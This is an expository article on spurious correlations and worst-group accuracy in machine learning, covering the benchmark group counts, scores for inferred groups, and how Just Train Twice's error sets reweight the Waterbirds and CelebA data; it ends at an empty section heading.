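# How well inferred groups match true groups, and what that says about worst-group accuracy

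## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the scores for inferred groups

A spurious correlation is a link, present in the training set, between a class label and a feature that does not define the label. For example, most photographs of ducks show water, so a classifier trained to tell ducks from woodpeckers can get most of its training images right from the background alone. It will then tend to fail on a duck in a forest. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls the misleading feature the spurious attribute. Each combination of a class label and a value of the spurious attribute is a group, so ducks on water are one group and ducks in forests are another.

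Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples. If a group makes up one per cent of the data, a model can do badly on it at almost no cost to the average. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on whichever group the model gets wrong most often:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(\theta)=\min_{g}\;\Pr\big(f_\theta(x)=y \,\big|\, \text{group } g\big)$$

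A model's average accuracy can be much higher than its worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier with ERM on a bird-image benchmark and measured 97.0% accuracy on average but 63.7% on the worst group. When they used each training image's true group during training, worst-group accuracy rose to 91.4%.

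Labeling the groups in a whole training set costs money, and someone has to know in advance which attribute to label. Some methods do without these labels by using an algorithm to guess the groups and then training on the guess. On benchmarks with true groups, researchers can score the guess and compare that score with the method's final worst-group accuracy. The definitions of the two measures don't guarantee that they rise and fall together.

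### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of the photographs in one collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. Water backgrounds show an ocean or lake, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put about 95% of each class on its matching background, so the four groups are 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The groups of 184 and 56 are the minority groups, where the usual link between bird and background fails.

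CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits. The classifier has to tell blond hair from non-blond, and gender is the spurious attribute. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men, so blond men form a very small group.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*), because 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions.

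CivilComments is a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as female, Muslim or Black. In the training set, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of those that don't.

| Benchmark | Group | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
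| | landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 1.2% |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | non-blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | non-blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% |
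| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% |
| CivilComments (four-group version) | non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% |
| | non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% |

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives these counts, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the same ones for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 3,486 and 1,069 for the two large Waterbirds groups, and each differs by twelve images from the count above.

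CivilComments has two versions. One has four groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. The other has sixteen groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of eight identities. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that these sixteen groups overlap, since one comment can mention several identities. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

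For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, and the test set has 642. They could not add blond men to CelebA, and its test set has only 180, so a single photograph changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 2.3 points for their best CelebA result, so a two-point gap between methods on CelebA is weak evidence that one is better.

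The benchmarks also pose different problems. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the association between label and spurious attribute with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.31 on CelebA, 0.25 on MultiNLI and 0.19 on CivilComments. On CelebA and CivilComments the classes are also very unequal, with 5.7 non-blond faces to each blond one and nearly eight non-toxic comments to each toxic one. A method may improve worst-group accuracy on these two datasets by handling the rare class better, even if its inferred groups match the true groups poorly.

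### Guess the groups, then train on the guess

*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) calls this two-step recipe the group-learning setting. Researchers make the guess in several ways. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) briefly trains a first model with ERM and collects its error set, the training examples it gets wrong. A briefly trained model should have learned the easy spurious attribute and little else, so its mistakes should fall mostly on examples where that attribute is misleading. Zeng and colleagues instead cluster the examples within each class. Other researchers label the attribute by hand on a small sample and train a classifier to extend those labels to the rest.

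The second step gives some of the inferred groups more influence on training. In upweighting, chosen examples count more often than the others. If $E$ is the chosen set and $\lambda$ the upweighting factor, the training loss becomes

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model. Subsampling works from the opposite end and discards examples until all groups are the same size. With the true Waterbirds groups that would leave 4 × 56 = 224 images out of 4,795, which is a high price.

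Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the objective itself. It replaces the average loss over the dataset with the average loss of the group that currently has the highest one:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of example $i$ and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Sagawa and colleagues solve this by keeping a running weight for each group. At each step the algorithm raises a group's weight according to its current loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and then updates the model with each example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight. The weights in group DRO therefore change with the losses during training, whereas upweighting uses weights fixed before training starts.

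With inferred groups, the $g_i$ in this formula are guesses. Training then minimises the loss of the worst *inferred* group, while the researcher still reports accuracy on the worst *true* group. The two objectives coincide if the guesses are perfect. Otherwise they may be similar or very different, and we can't tell which from the formula alone. Most of these methods also use true group labels on a small validation set to choose hyperparameters and the stopping point, so true labels can influence the final model even though training uses inferred groups.

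### Scoring the guess

A small calculation on Waterbirds shows how the scores behave. Suppose a group classifier guesses the background of every waterbird image and is right 90% of the time in each of the two waterbird groups. It then finds about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land. It also errs on a tenth of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, which is about 106 images. A per-group confusion matrix, with a row for each true group and a column for each inferred one, lays this out:

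| | Inferred: on land | Inferred: on water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: waterbird on land | 50 | 6 | 56 |
| True: waterbird on water | 106 | 951 | 1,057 |
| Total | 156 | 957 | 1,113 |

*Recall* is the share of a true group that is in the inferred set, here 50 out of 56, or about 90%. *Precision* is the share of the inferred set that belongs to the true group, here 50 out of 156, or 32%. So about two thirds of the images that the classifier marks as waterbirds on land are something else, even though it is right nine times out of ten in both groups.

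Precision is low because of the base rate. Waterbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by nineteen to one, so a classifier that is right 90% of the time in each group wrongly marks more waterbirds as "on land" than it correctly finds there. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, it would have to be right on about 99.5% of the waterbirds on water. On other benchmarks, a classifier that was right 90% of the time in each group of the class would reach 35% precision for blond men and 17% for entailments with a negation word. Low precision may thus come from quite a good group classifier. Plain accuracy is a worse guide, since marking every waterbird as "on water" would be right 95% of the time but find none of the 56 on land.

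*Enrichment* corrects for the base rate. It divides a group's share of the inferred set by its share of the training data:

$$\text{enrichment}=\frac{\text{precision}}{n_g/n}$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set. In the example it is 32% divided by 1.2%, or about 27. The inferred set is 27 times as rich in waterbirds on land as the training data are.

Precision doesn't count the group members that the guess missed, so an inferred set of one correct image scores 100%. Recall doesn't penalize false positives, so the whole training set also scores 100%. Enrichment doesn't reflect the size of the inferred set, and its maximum depends on the group. The maximum is 86 for waterbirds on land but only 1.4 for landbirds on land, so comparing enrichments between groups of very different size is risky. The confusion matrix gives all three scores and also shows which group the false positives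 come from. But it isn't a single number, so papers seldom rank methods by it, and it still doesn't distinguish between members of the same group.

Some papers want one number for the whole guess and use the adjusted Rand index (ARI). This score compares two partitions of the same data, meaning two ways of dividing all the examples into groups that do not overlap. It works on pairs of examples and asks how often two examples that share a true group also share an inferred one. Let $n_{kk'}$ be the number of examples in true group $k$ and inferred group $k'$, and let $a_k$ and $b_{k'}$ be the sizes of those groups. The formula, in the form that Zeng and colleagues use, is

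$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{k,k'}\binom{n_{kk'}}{2}-\Big[\sum_k\binom{a_k}{2}\sum_{k'}\binom{b_{k'}}{2}\Big]\Big/\binom{n}{2}}{\tfrac12\Big[\sum_k\binom{a_k}{2}+\sum_{k'}\binom{b_{k'}}{2}\Big]-\Big[\sum_k\binom{a_k}{2}\sum_{k'}\binom{b_{k'}}{2}\Big]\Big/\binom{n}{2}}$$

The term in square brackets, divided by the total number of pairs, is the agreement expected by chance. Subtracting it from both the numerator and the denominator gives a score of 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for a random one.

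Because ARI counts pairs, large groups dominate it, roughly in proportion to the square of their size. Of the 6.7 million pairs of Waterbirds training images that share a true group, 91% are pairs of landbirds on land. Only 1,540, or about one in 4,300, are pairs of waterbirds on land. A guess that separates the landbirds perfectly by background but puts all the waterbirds together fails completely to identify the smallest group, waterbirds on land, yet its ARI is 0.99. Using the class labels as the groups, with no inference, gives an ARI of 0.87. A classifier that guesses the background correctly 90% of the time in each of the four groups, and so finds nine tenths of both minority groups, gets 0.77.

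The order reverses if one computes ARI separately within each class. The bare class labels then score 0, and the 90% classifier scores 0.38 in both classes. An ARI is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper makes clear which of the two calculations produced it. Neither calculation can be applied to the sixteen-group version of CivilComments, because its groups overlap and so do not form a partition.

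### What the guess is supposed to match

Papers also differ in what they compare the inferred groups with. Liu and colleagues compute precision and recall against the single worst group, the one where an ERM model has its lowest test accuracy. This is not always the smallest group. On MultiNLI, it is the 1,992 neutral pairs with a negation word, although entailments with a negation word are rarer.

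Another possible target is all the minority groups pooled together, on the reasoning that the inferred groups should separate examples where the spurious attribute helps from examples where it misleads. The pool is clearly defined on Waterbirds, where it holds 184 + 56 = 240 images, but papers define it differently on CelebA. Liu and colleagues count non-blond women as a minority group because the usual link joins women with blond hair, even though non-blond women are the largest group in the dataset. LaBonte and colleagues count the smaller group within each class, which includes non-blond men instead. Blond men are the only group on both lists, and they make up about 2% of the pool under either definition. An inferred set could therefore have very high recall for "the minority groups" of CelebA without containing any blond men. It is safer to reserve the term on CelebA for blond men, the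 only small group in which the link fails.

The hardest target is the full partition, with every example in its correct group. ARI measures how well the inferred groups match this partition, and group DRO formally takes the partition as input.

The same inferred minority set can score very differently against the three targets. A set of exactly the 184 landbirds on water would have 100% precision and 77% recall against the pooled minority groups. Combined with the class labels, it would give the partition with an ARI of 0.99. But if the worst group is waterbirds on land, as it was for the ERM model of Liu and colleagues, the set's precision and recall for that group are both zero.

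None of these scores describes how the second training step uses the inferred groups, but the effective group share comes closer. It is the share of the total training weight that a true group receives after upweighting. Waterbirds on land start with a share of 1.2%. If the 156 images from the base-rate example count twenty times each, that share rises to 13%. With perfect labels for the group and the same factor, it would be 19%. So even with a precision of 32% instead of 100%, the group gets about two thirds of the share it would get with perfect labels, and a larger upweighting factor could make up the difference. The false positives also gain weight, and whether that does harm depends on which group they come from.

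A poor score for the inferred groups can therefore accompany high worst-group accuracy. Conversely, even with perfect groups, training may still fail to make the model generalise from 56 images. Researchers disagree about how much the quality of the inferred groups matters. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) argues that more precise inference is necessary, whereas Liu and colleagues obtained large gains from error sets in which fewer than one in five examples belonged to the worst group.

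## Just Train Twice: large gains from an error set with low precision

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, infers groups only roughly. It divides training examples into those inside the error set and those outside it, and within the error set it does not distinguish a waterbird on land from a landbird on water. On all four benchmarks, the error set contains most of the worst group, but at least four in five examples in the set belong to other groups. The final model still has higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on all four.

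### The algorithm

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an identification model on the whole training set with ERM, and stop after $T$ epochs (passes through the data).
2. Run this model on the same training set and collect the examples it misclassifies. They form the error set $E$.
3. Build a larger training set that contains each example of $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a final model on the larger set, again with ERM.

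Repeating an example $\lambda$ times has the same effect as multiplying its loss by $\lambda$, so $\lambda=1$ would be ordinary ERM.

If the first round of training runs too long, a large network can fit nearly every training example and leave an almost empty error set. On Waterbirds, the final worst-group accuracy is high when the first round lasts between 40 and 60 epochs and drops on either side of that range.

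Liu and colleagues also train both models with $\ell_2$ regularisation, which penalises large weights. On Waterbirds, JTT did best with a penalty coefficient of 1 and the ERM baseline with 0.0001. The researchers tried the same three combinations of learning rate and penalty for both methods, so the stronger penalty alone doesn't explain JTT's advantage.

"Just Train Twice" chooses $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with true group labels. JTT depends heavily on this criterion. Choosing by average accuracy instead gives a worst-group accuracy of only 62.5% on Waterbirds. The selected values were $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$ for Waterbirds, $T=1$ and $\lambda=50$ for CelebA, and $T=2$ and $\lambda=6$ for both text datasets.

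### Scores and accuracies on the four benchmarks

The table lists the error set's recall and precision for the worst group, along with the worst-group accuracy of three methods. Of these methods, only Group DRO trains on true group labels.

| Benchmark | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
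| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (sixteen groups) | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. Higher precision doesn't always go with a larger gain, since precision is more than twice as high on Waterbirds as on CivilComments. MultiNLI, however, has the lowest precision, the lowest recall and the smallest gain. Four benchmarks with different tasks and upweighting factors are too few to establish a relation between precision and gain, but they show that JTT can produce a very large gain with an error set whose precision is below 10%.

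On CivilComments, the error set is nearly the same as the toxic class. All eight toxic groups have an enrichment of about 8.5, close to the 8.8 or so they would have if the set contained exactly the toxic comments, and all eight non-toxic groups are below 0.1. JTT may therefore work there mainly by giving the rare class more weight, and Liu and colleagues note that simple class balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

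The size of the Waterbirds gain is less certain than the table suggests. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, list JTT at 63.6% and ERM at 57.9%, a gain of about 6 points instead of 14. Group DRO is also much lower in their comparison, at 72.5%, so the difference probably comes from the training set-up and not JTT alone. Their JTT figures for CelebA and MultiNLI, 81.6% and 72.6%, are close to those of Liu and colleagues.

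### Rebuilding the Waterbirds error set

Recall and precision describe only the worst group, but each group's enrichment shows what else JTT upweights. On Waterbirds, a recall of 87.5% means the error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. If those 49 are 19.1% of the set, it has about 257 images. Each group's share of those images is its enrichment multiplied by its share of the training data.

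| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in error set | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird, land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 87.5% |
| landbird, water | 184 | 6.97 | 68 | 37.0% |
| waterbird, water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 12.9% |
| landbird, land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Total | 4,795 | | 257 | |

These counts reproduce all four published enrichments if one rounds the percentages to one decimal place before dividing.

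More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, a majority group whose background matches the class label. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance causes this. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a briefly trained model tends to predict "landbird" whatever the background. The error set has a precision of 46% and a recall of 49% for the two minority groups together. Combining it with the class labels gives a partition with an ARI of 0.90, hardly better than the 0.87 of the class labels alone.

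So the error set scores badly against every target except recall for the worst group, and yet JTT gains 14 points with it.

### From recall to training weight

The total weight that each group receives in the second round of training helps to explain the gain. Let $r_g$ be the error set's recall for group $g$. Then $n_g r_g$ of the group's examples count $\lambda$ times and the remaining $n_g(1-r_g)$ count once, which gives the group a total weight of

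$$W_g=\lambda n_g r_g+n_g(1-r_g)=n_g\big(1+(\lambda-1)\,r_g\big).$$

Dividing $W_g$ by the sum over all groups gives the effective group share. With the 100-fold upweighting that Liu and colleagues used on Waterbirds, the result is:

| Group | Share of training data | Weight $W_g$ at $\lambda=100$ | Effective group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird, land | 1.2% | 4,907 | 16.2% |
| landbird, water | 3.8% | 6,916 | 22.9% |
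| waterbird, water | 22.0% | 14,521 | 48.0% |
| landbird, land | 73.0% | 3,894 | 12.9% |

Waterbirds on land go from about 1.2% of the training weight to about 17%. JTT discards no landbirds on land, but their share falls from 73% to 13% because only four of them are in the error set.

Reweighting splits each class's weight more evenly between land and water backgrounds. The share on water falls from 95% to 75% for waterbirds and rises from 5% to 64% for landbirds. Cramér's V, which measures the association between class and background, drops from 0.87 to 0.11. A rule that predicts the class from the background alone is right for 95% of the original training set but only 61% of the reweighted one, slightly worse than the 64% from calling every bird a waterbird. The second model therefore has little to gain from using the background, even though the error set is a poor guess at the groups.

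Precision comes into this too. With $p_g$ for the share of the error set that belongs to group $g$, one can rewrite the effective group share as

$$s_g=(1-w)\,\frac{n_g}{n}+w\,p_g,\qquad w=\frac{(\lambda-1)\,|E|}{n+(\lambda-1)\,|E|}.$$

The effective share is therefore an average of the group's original share and the precision for that group, and it approaches the precision as $\lambda$ grows. For the worst group on Waterbirds, the limit is the precision of 19.1%, and $\lambda=100$ already gives a share of 16.2%. That limit is not far from the 25% of training weight that each of four groups would have under perfect balance, even though it looks poor as a precision score for a group classifier.

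On MultiNLI, the error set has roughly 60,000 sentence pairs, nearly three in ten of the training set, and 2.2% of them are neutral pairs with a negation word. Upweighting the error set therefore can't raise this group's share of the total training weight above 2.2%, and $\lambda=6$ raises it only from 1.0% to about 1.7%. Upweighting still weakens the correlation between negation words and contradiction, since contradictions fall from 76% of the weight of pairs with a negation word to about 53%. But contradictions make up only about 36% of the weight of the other pairs, so a negation word still helps predict contradiction. This is consistent with the smaller gain on MultiNLI, though it doesn't prove that the weights are the cause.

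*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) also examines this quantity. Its method weights each example according to how badly an ERM model predicts it, and the paper plots the total weight in each Waterbirds group.

### Changing the error set on purpose

Liu and colleagues tested two changes to the Waterbirds error set. The first removed all the waterbirds on water. The second replaced each example with a random one from the same true group, which keeps the group composition but changes the individual images. The table also includes weights calculated from the formula above, with $\lambda$ held at 100.

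| Upweighted set | Precision for waterbirds on land | Effective share of waterbirds on land | Water backgrounds among waterbirds | Water backgrounds among landbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | n/a | 1% | 95% | 5% | 72.6% |
| full error set | 19% | 16% | 75% | 64% | 86.7% |
| without waterbirds on water | 40% | 29% | 18% | 64% | 80.7% |
| random replacements from the same groups | 19% | 16% | 75% | 64% | 86% |

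Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set more than doubles precision for the worst group and leaves recall unchanged, but worst-group accuracy falls by six points. This is probably because most of the waterbird weight is now on land and most of the landbird weight is on water, which reverses the correlation between bird type and background. A model that learned to classify birds on land as waterbirds would be right for 70% of the training weight. The waterbirds on water were false positives, but including them had prevented this reversal.

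A good error set may not need to contain false positives. In a similar experiment in their appendix, Liu and colleagues removed either all the majority examples or all the minority examples from the error set, and accuracy fell both times. They note that they kept the upweighting factor tuned for the full set. With a factor of about 21 instead of 100, the error set without waterbirds on water would give waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water equal total weight. Retuning the factor might have recovered some of the six points.

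Just Train Twice also reports a baseline that upweights all the minority examples using the true group labels, giving an upweighted set with perfect precision and recall for the pooled minority groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.9%, eleven points below JTT. An upweighting factor of 19 would have given the two backgrounds equal weight within each class, but waterbirds would still have had only 23% of the total weight, compared with 64% under JTT. The gap was larger on CelebA, at 57.2% against 81.1%, but there the upweighted set included the non-blond women, the largest group in the data. These results are evidence against using one upweighting factor for all minority groups, but not against accurate group labels, since group DRO weights each group separately and reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

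### High precision with low recall: CVaR DRO

JTT resembles conditional value at risk (CVaR) DRO, an older method that also gives more weight to examples with a high loss. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples that currently have the highest loss, and ignores the rest. If $\alpha$ is close to the smallest group's share of the training data, a model that does well on this objective can't do very badly on any group. The method needs no group labels for training.

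On CelebA, Liu and colleagues got their best CVaR DRO result with $\alpha=0.00852$, the share of blond men in the data. At this setting, CVaR DRO upweights blond men with slightly higher precision than JTT, but it upweights only 13% of them at a time, compared with nearly 95% for JTT. Its worst-group accuracy is 64.4%, compared with 81.1% for JTT.

The sets differ in recall because they differ in size. The CVaR set has about 1,387 images, as many as there are blond men, so its precision and recall are both about 13%, or roughly 180 blond men. JTT's error set has about 14,000 images, including some 1,300 blond men. Blond men get a smaller share of the training weight under JTT, about 8%, because CVaR DRO gives no weight to images outside its set. A large share of the weight apparently helps less when it falls on only 180 images of the group.

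Recall is not the only difference, however. JTT computes its error set once, while CVaR DRO picks a new set at every step. On Waterbirds, where the best $\alpha$ was 0.2, its set at times contained only 20% of the waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy was 75.9%. To test the effect of updating, Liu and colleagues changed JTT so that it recomputed the error set every $K$ epochs from the mistakes of the final model, and tuned the other settings again for each $K$:

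| Epochs between updates ($K$) | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% |
| 50 | 88.6% |

Updating the error set frequently lowers worst-group accuracy by ten points or more, while updating it every 30 or 50 epochs doesn't. This makes sense if the second model stops failing on the minority groups once they have extra weight. Those groups then drop out of the error set and lose the weight, and the model can go back to relying on the background. The CelebA comparison therefore can't separate the effect of low recall from the effect of a changing error set.

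### Do the individual examples matter?

Liu and colleagues concluded from the replacement experiment that the group composition of the error set is important but that the exact examples don't seem to matter. If this were true in general, the effective group shares would be nearly all one needs to know about an error set. But the experiment supports the conclusion only on Waterbirds, and mostly for landbirds on water and waterbirds on water. The replacements hardly changed the worst group, waterbirds on land, because 49 of its 56 images were already in the error set, and a random draw of 49 from the 56 will include about 43 of the same images.

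Results in the same paper's appendix at first seem to contradict this. Worst-group accuracy fell significantly when Liu and colleagues replaced the majority examples in the error set with random majority examples, but this time they drew from both majority groups together. The error set has 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land, whereas a random draw would give about 32 and 108. Waterbirds would fall from 64% of the training weight to about 30%, and this change in class balance could explain the drop in accuracy even if it didn't matter which individual images were used. Liu and colleagues also consider this explanation.

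Later experiments give stronger reasons to doubt the claim. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, studied which majority examples cause a network to learn a spurious correlation. They removed every pair with a negation word from the MultiNLI training set, then added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. They tested the network on pairs from the other classes with "never" added. Accuracy was 55.2% when the 100 contradictions were the easiest to learn, 1.0% when they were the hardest, and 67.4% when "never" appeared nowhere in training. The two runs with "never" in training had identical group counts, but their accuracies differed by 54 points.

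Their explanation is that a network doesn't need the spurious attribute for an example it can easily classify from the real content, but for a hard example, using the attribute is the easiest way to reduce the loss. They found the same pattern with images by drawing a line through 100 pictures of one class in a ten-class dataset. When they chose the hardest pictures, the network misclassified nearly all test images of another class after the line was added to them. It made almost no such mistakes when they chose the easiest pictures.

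This suggests a problem for JTT, because the 136 waterbirds on water in its error set are hard majority examples, and JTT counts each of them a hundred times. If Mulchandani and Kim are right, replacing them with ordinary waterbirds on water should help, but it made no visible difference in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that background and bird type are almost uncorrelated in the reweighted Waterbirds data. In the "never" experiment, by contrast, the word predicted the class perfectly, because every training example containing it was a contradiction. Hard majority examples may do harm only while the spurious attribute still helps to predict the class.

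Jain and colleagues found that the choice of majority examples also matters in a less artificial setting. They trained a classifier to tell young from old faces in a version of CelebA with about 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority examples, where gender was the spurious attribute. Balancing the groups by discarding 30,000 majority examples at random gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 56.7% for ERM. They then estimated how each training example affects the model's predictions on each validation group, and removed the examples that most hurt the groups on which the model did poorly. Removing about 10,000 examples this way gave 75.6%, although majority examples must still have outnumbered minority ones by at least three to one. Many of the removed examples came from categories such as young people with grey hair, and many of the images in the most harmful categories had wrong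 labels.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested how the choice of examples within each group, including the minority groups, affects worst-group accuracy. They trained on small subsets of Waterbirds and of a dataset of car photographs, keeping the number of examples from each group fixed and varying only how they picked them. They measured an example's difficulty as the distance between a trained model's predicted probabilities and the true label, which is close to what JTT uses to select mistakes. In very small subsets, training on the hardest examples of each group gave no better worst-group accuracy than training on random or easy ones, and often gave worse. They present this as a caveat for methods that look for minority examples by their difficulty.

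JTT doesn't discard data, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But on Waterbirds, the 257 images it selects have 85% of the training weight, which is similar to training on a small subset. The caveat should matter most for minority groups that are only partly in the error set, such as landbirds on water (37% selected), and least for waterbirds on land, where JTT selects nearly all the images.

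The importance of individual examples is clearest when labels are wrong. If groups are computed from the labels, a landbird on land labelled "waterbird" is placed in the worst group. A good first model will predict "landbird", so the example enters the error set and counts a hundred times. If 5% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, about 175 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", three times the number of real waterbirds on land. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) describes how mislabelled majority examples come to dominate the error set in methods that retrain on one. Making the first model robust to noise doesn't help, because its predictions will still differ from the wrong labels.

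The standard benchmarks contain some errors of this kind. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, removed outliers from JTT's error set before upweighting it. They defined an outlier by its distance from the other examples of its class in the network's last hidden layer. On a larger version of MultiNLI, removing 1,821 outliers raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 77.3%. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 50.5% to 50.2%. They checked 100 outliers from each dataset by hand and found 10 annotation errors in MultiNLI and 24 in FEVER, compared with 4 and 1 among 100 ordinary examples. FEVER's outliers contained more annotation errors, yet removing them brought no gain, so the errors can't fully explain the improvement on MultiNLI. Hardly any of the MultiNLI outliers came from the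 worst group.

In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm that gives every example its own weight. It adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss of the worst groups in a small set with true group labels, and retrains only the last layer of the network. The weights that gave the best models differ widely within each group, and the total weight differs between groups. When Qiao and colleagues changed the class labels of up to 40% of the reweighted examples to wrong ones, the algorithm reduced the weights of nearly all mislabelled minority examples on Waterbirds to almost zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. With clean labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9%. They did not test giving every example the average weight of its group, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy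 comes from the differences within groups.

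## CelebA: gains that come from balancing the classes

More than half of the JTT error set on Waterbirds were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. The classes are even less balanced on CelebA, where only 15% of the training images show blond people. If the error set there is mostly blond people, upweighting it nearly balances the classes, so a high worst-group accuracy is poor evidence that JTT found the groups.

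### The CelebA error set is mostly blond women

Liu and colleagues published the enrichment of each CelebA group. Multiplying it by the group's share of the training data, as for Waterbirds, gives the approximate contents of the error set:

| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in error set | Share of error set | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blond, male | 1,387 | 10.44 | 1,300 | 9% | 95% |
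| blond, female | 22,880 | 5.42 | 10,700 | 76% | 47% |
| non-blond, male | 66,874 | 0.32 | 1,800 | 13% | 3% |
| non-blond, female | 71,629 | 0.01 | under 100 | under 1% | 0.1% |

About three quarters of the error set are blond women, who are the majority group in their class and fit the usual link between gender and hair colour. Blond men bring the blond share of the error set to 86%. The first model misclassifies blond men at twice the rate of blond women, but this only raises men's share of the blond images from 6% in the training data to 11% in the error set.

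Liu and colleagues chose an upweighting factor of 50 for CelebA, which raises blond faces from 15% of the training weight to a little over 70%, more than the 50% they would have with balanced classes. This does not weaken the link between gender and hair colour. The odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for women as for men in the training data, and about 17 times as high in the reweighted data, because the error set includes some non-blond men but hardly any non-blond women. JTT almost removed the correlation between bird and background on Waterbirds, but its 34-point gain on CelebA must come from something else, most likely the extra weight on the blond class.

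The accuracies fit this explanation. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues correctly classifies 99.3% of non-blond men and 95.1% of non-blond women, but only 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men, so it predicts "non-blond" too often. Giving the blond class more weight makes a model more likely to predict "blond", which helps blond men whether or not the model still uses gender. It also lowers average accuracy, which on CelebA is 88.0% for JTT and 95.6% for ERM. Most of that loss must fall on non-blond faces, which make up 87% of the test set.

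### Splitting by hair colour or by gender

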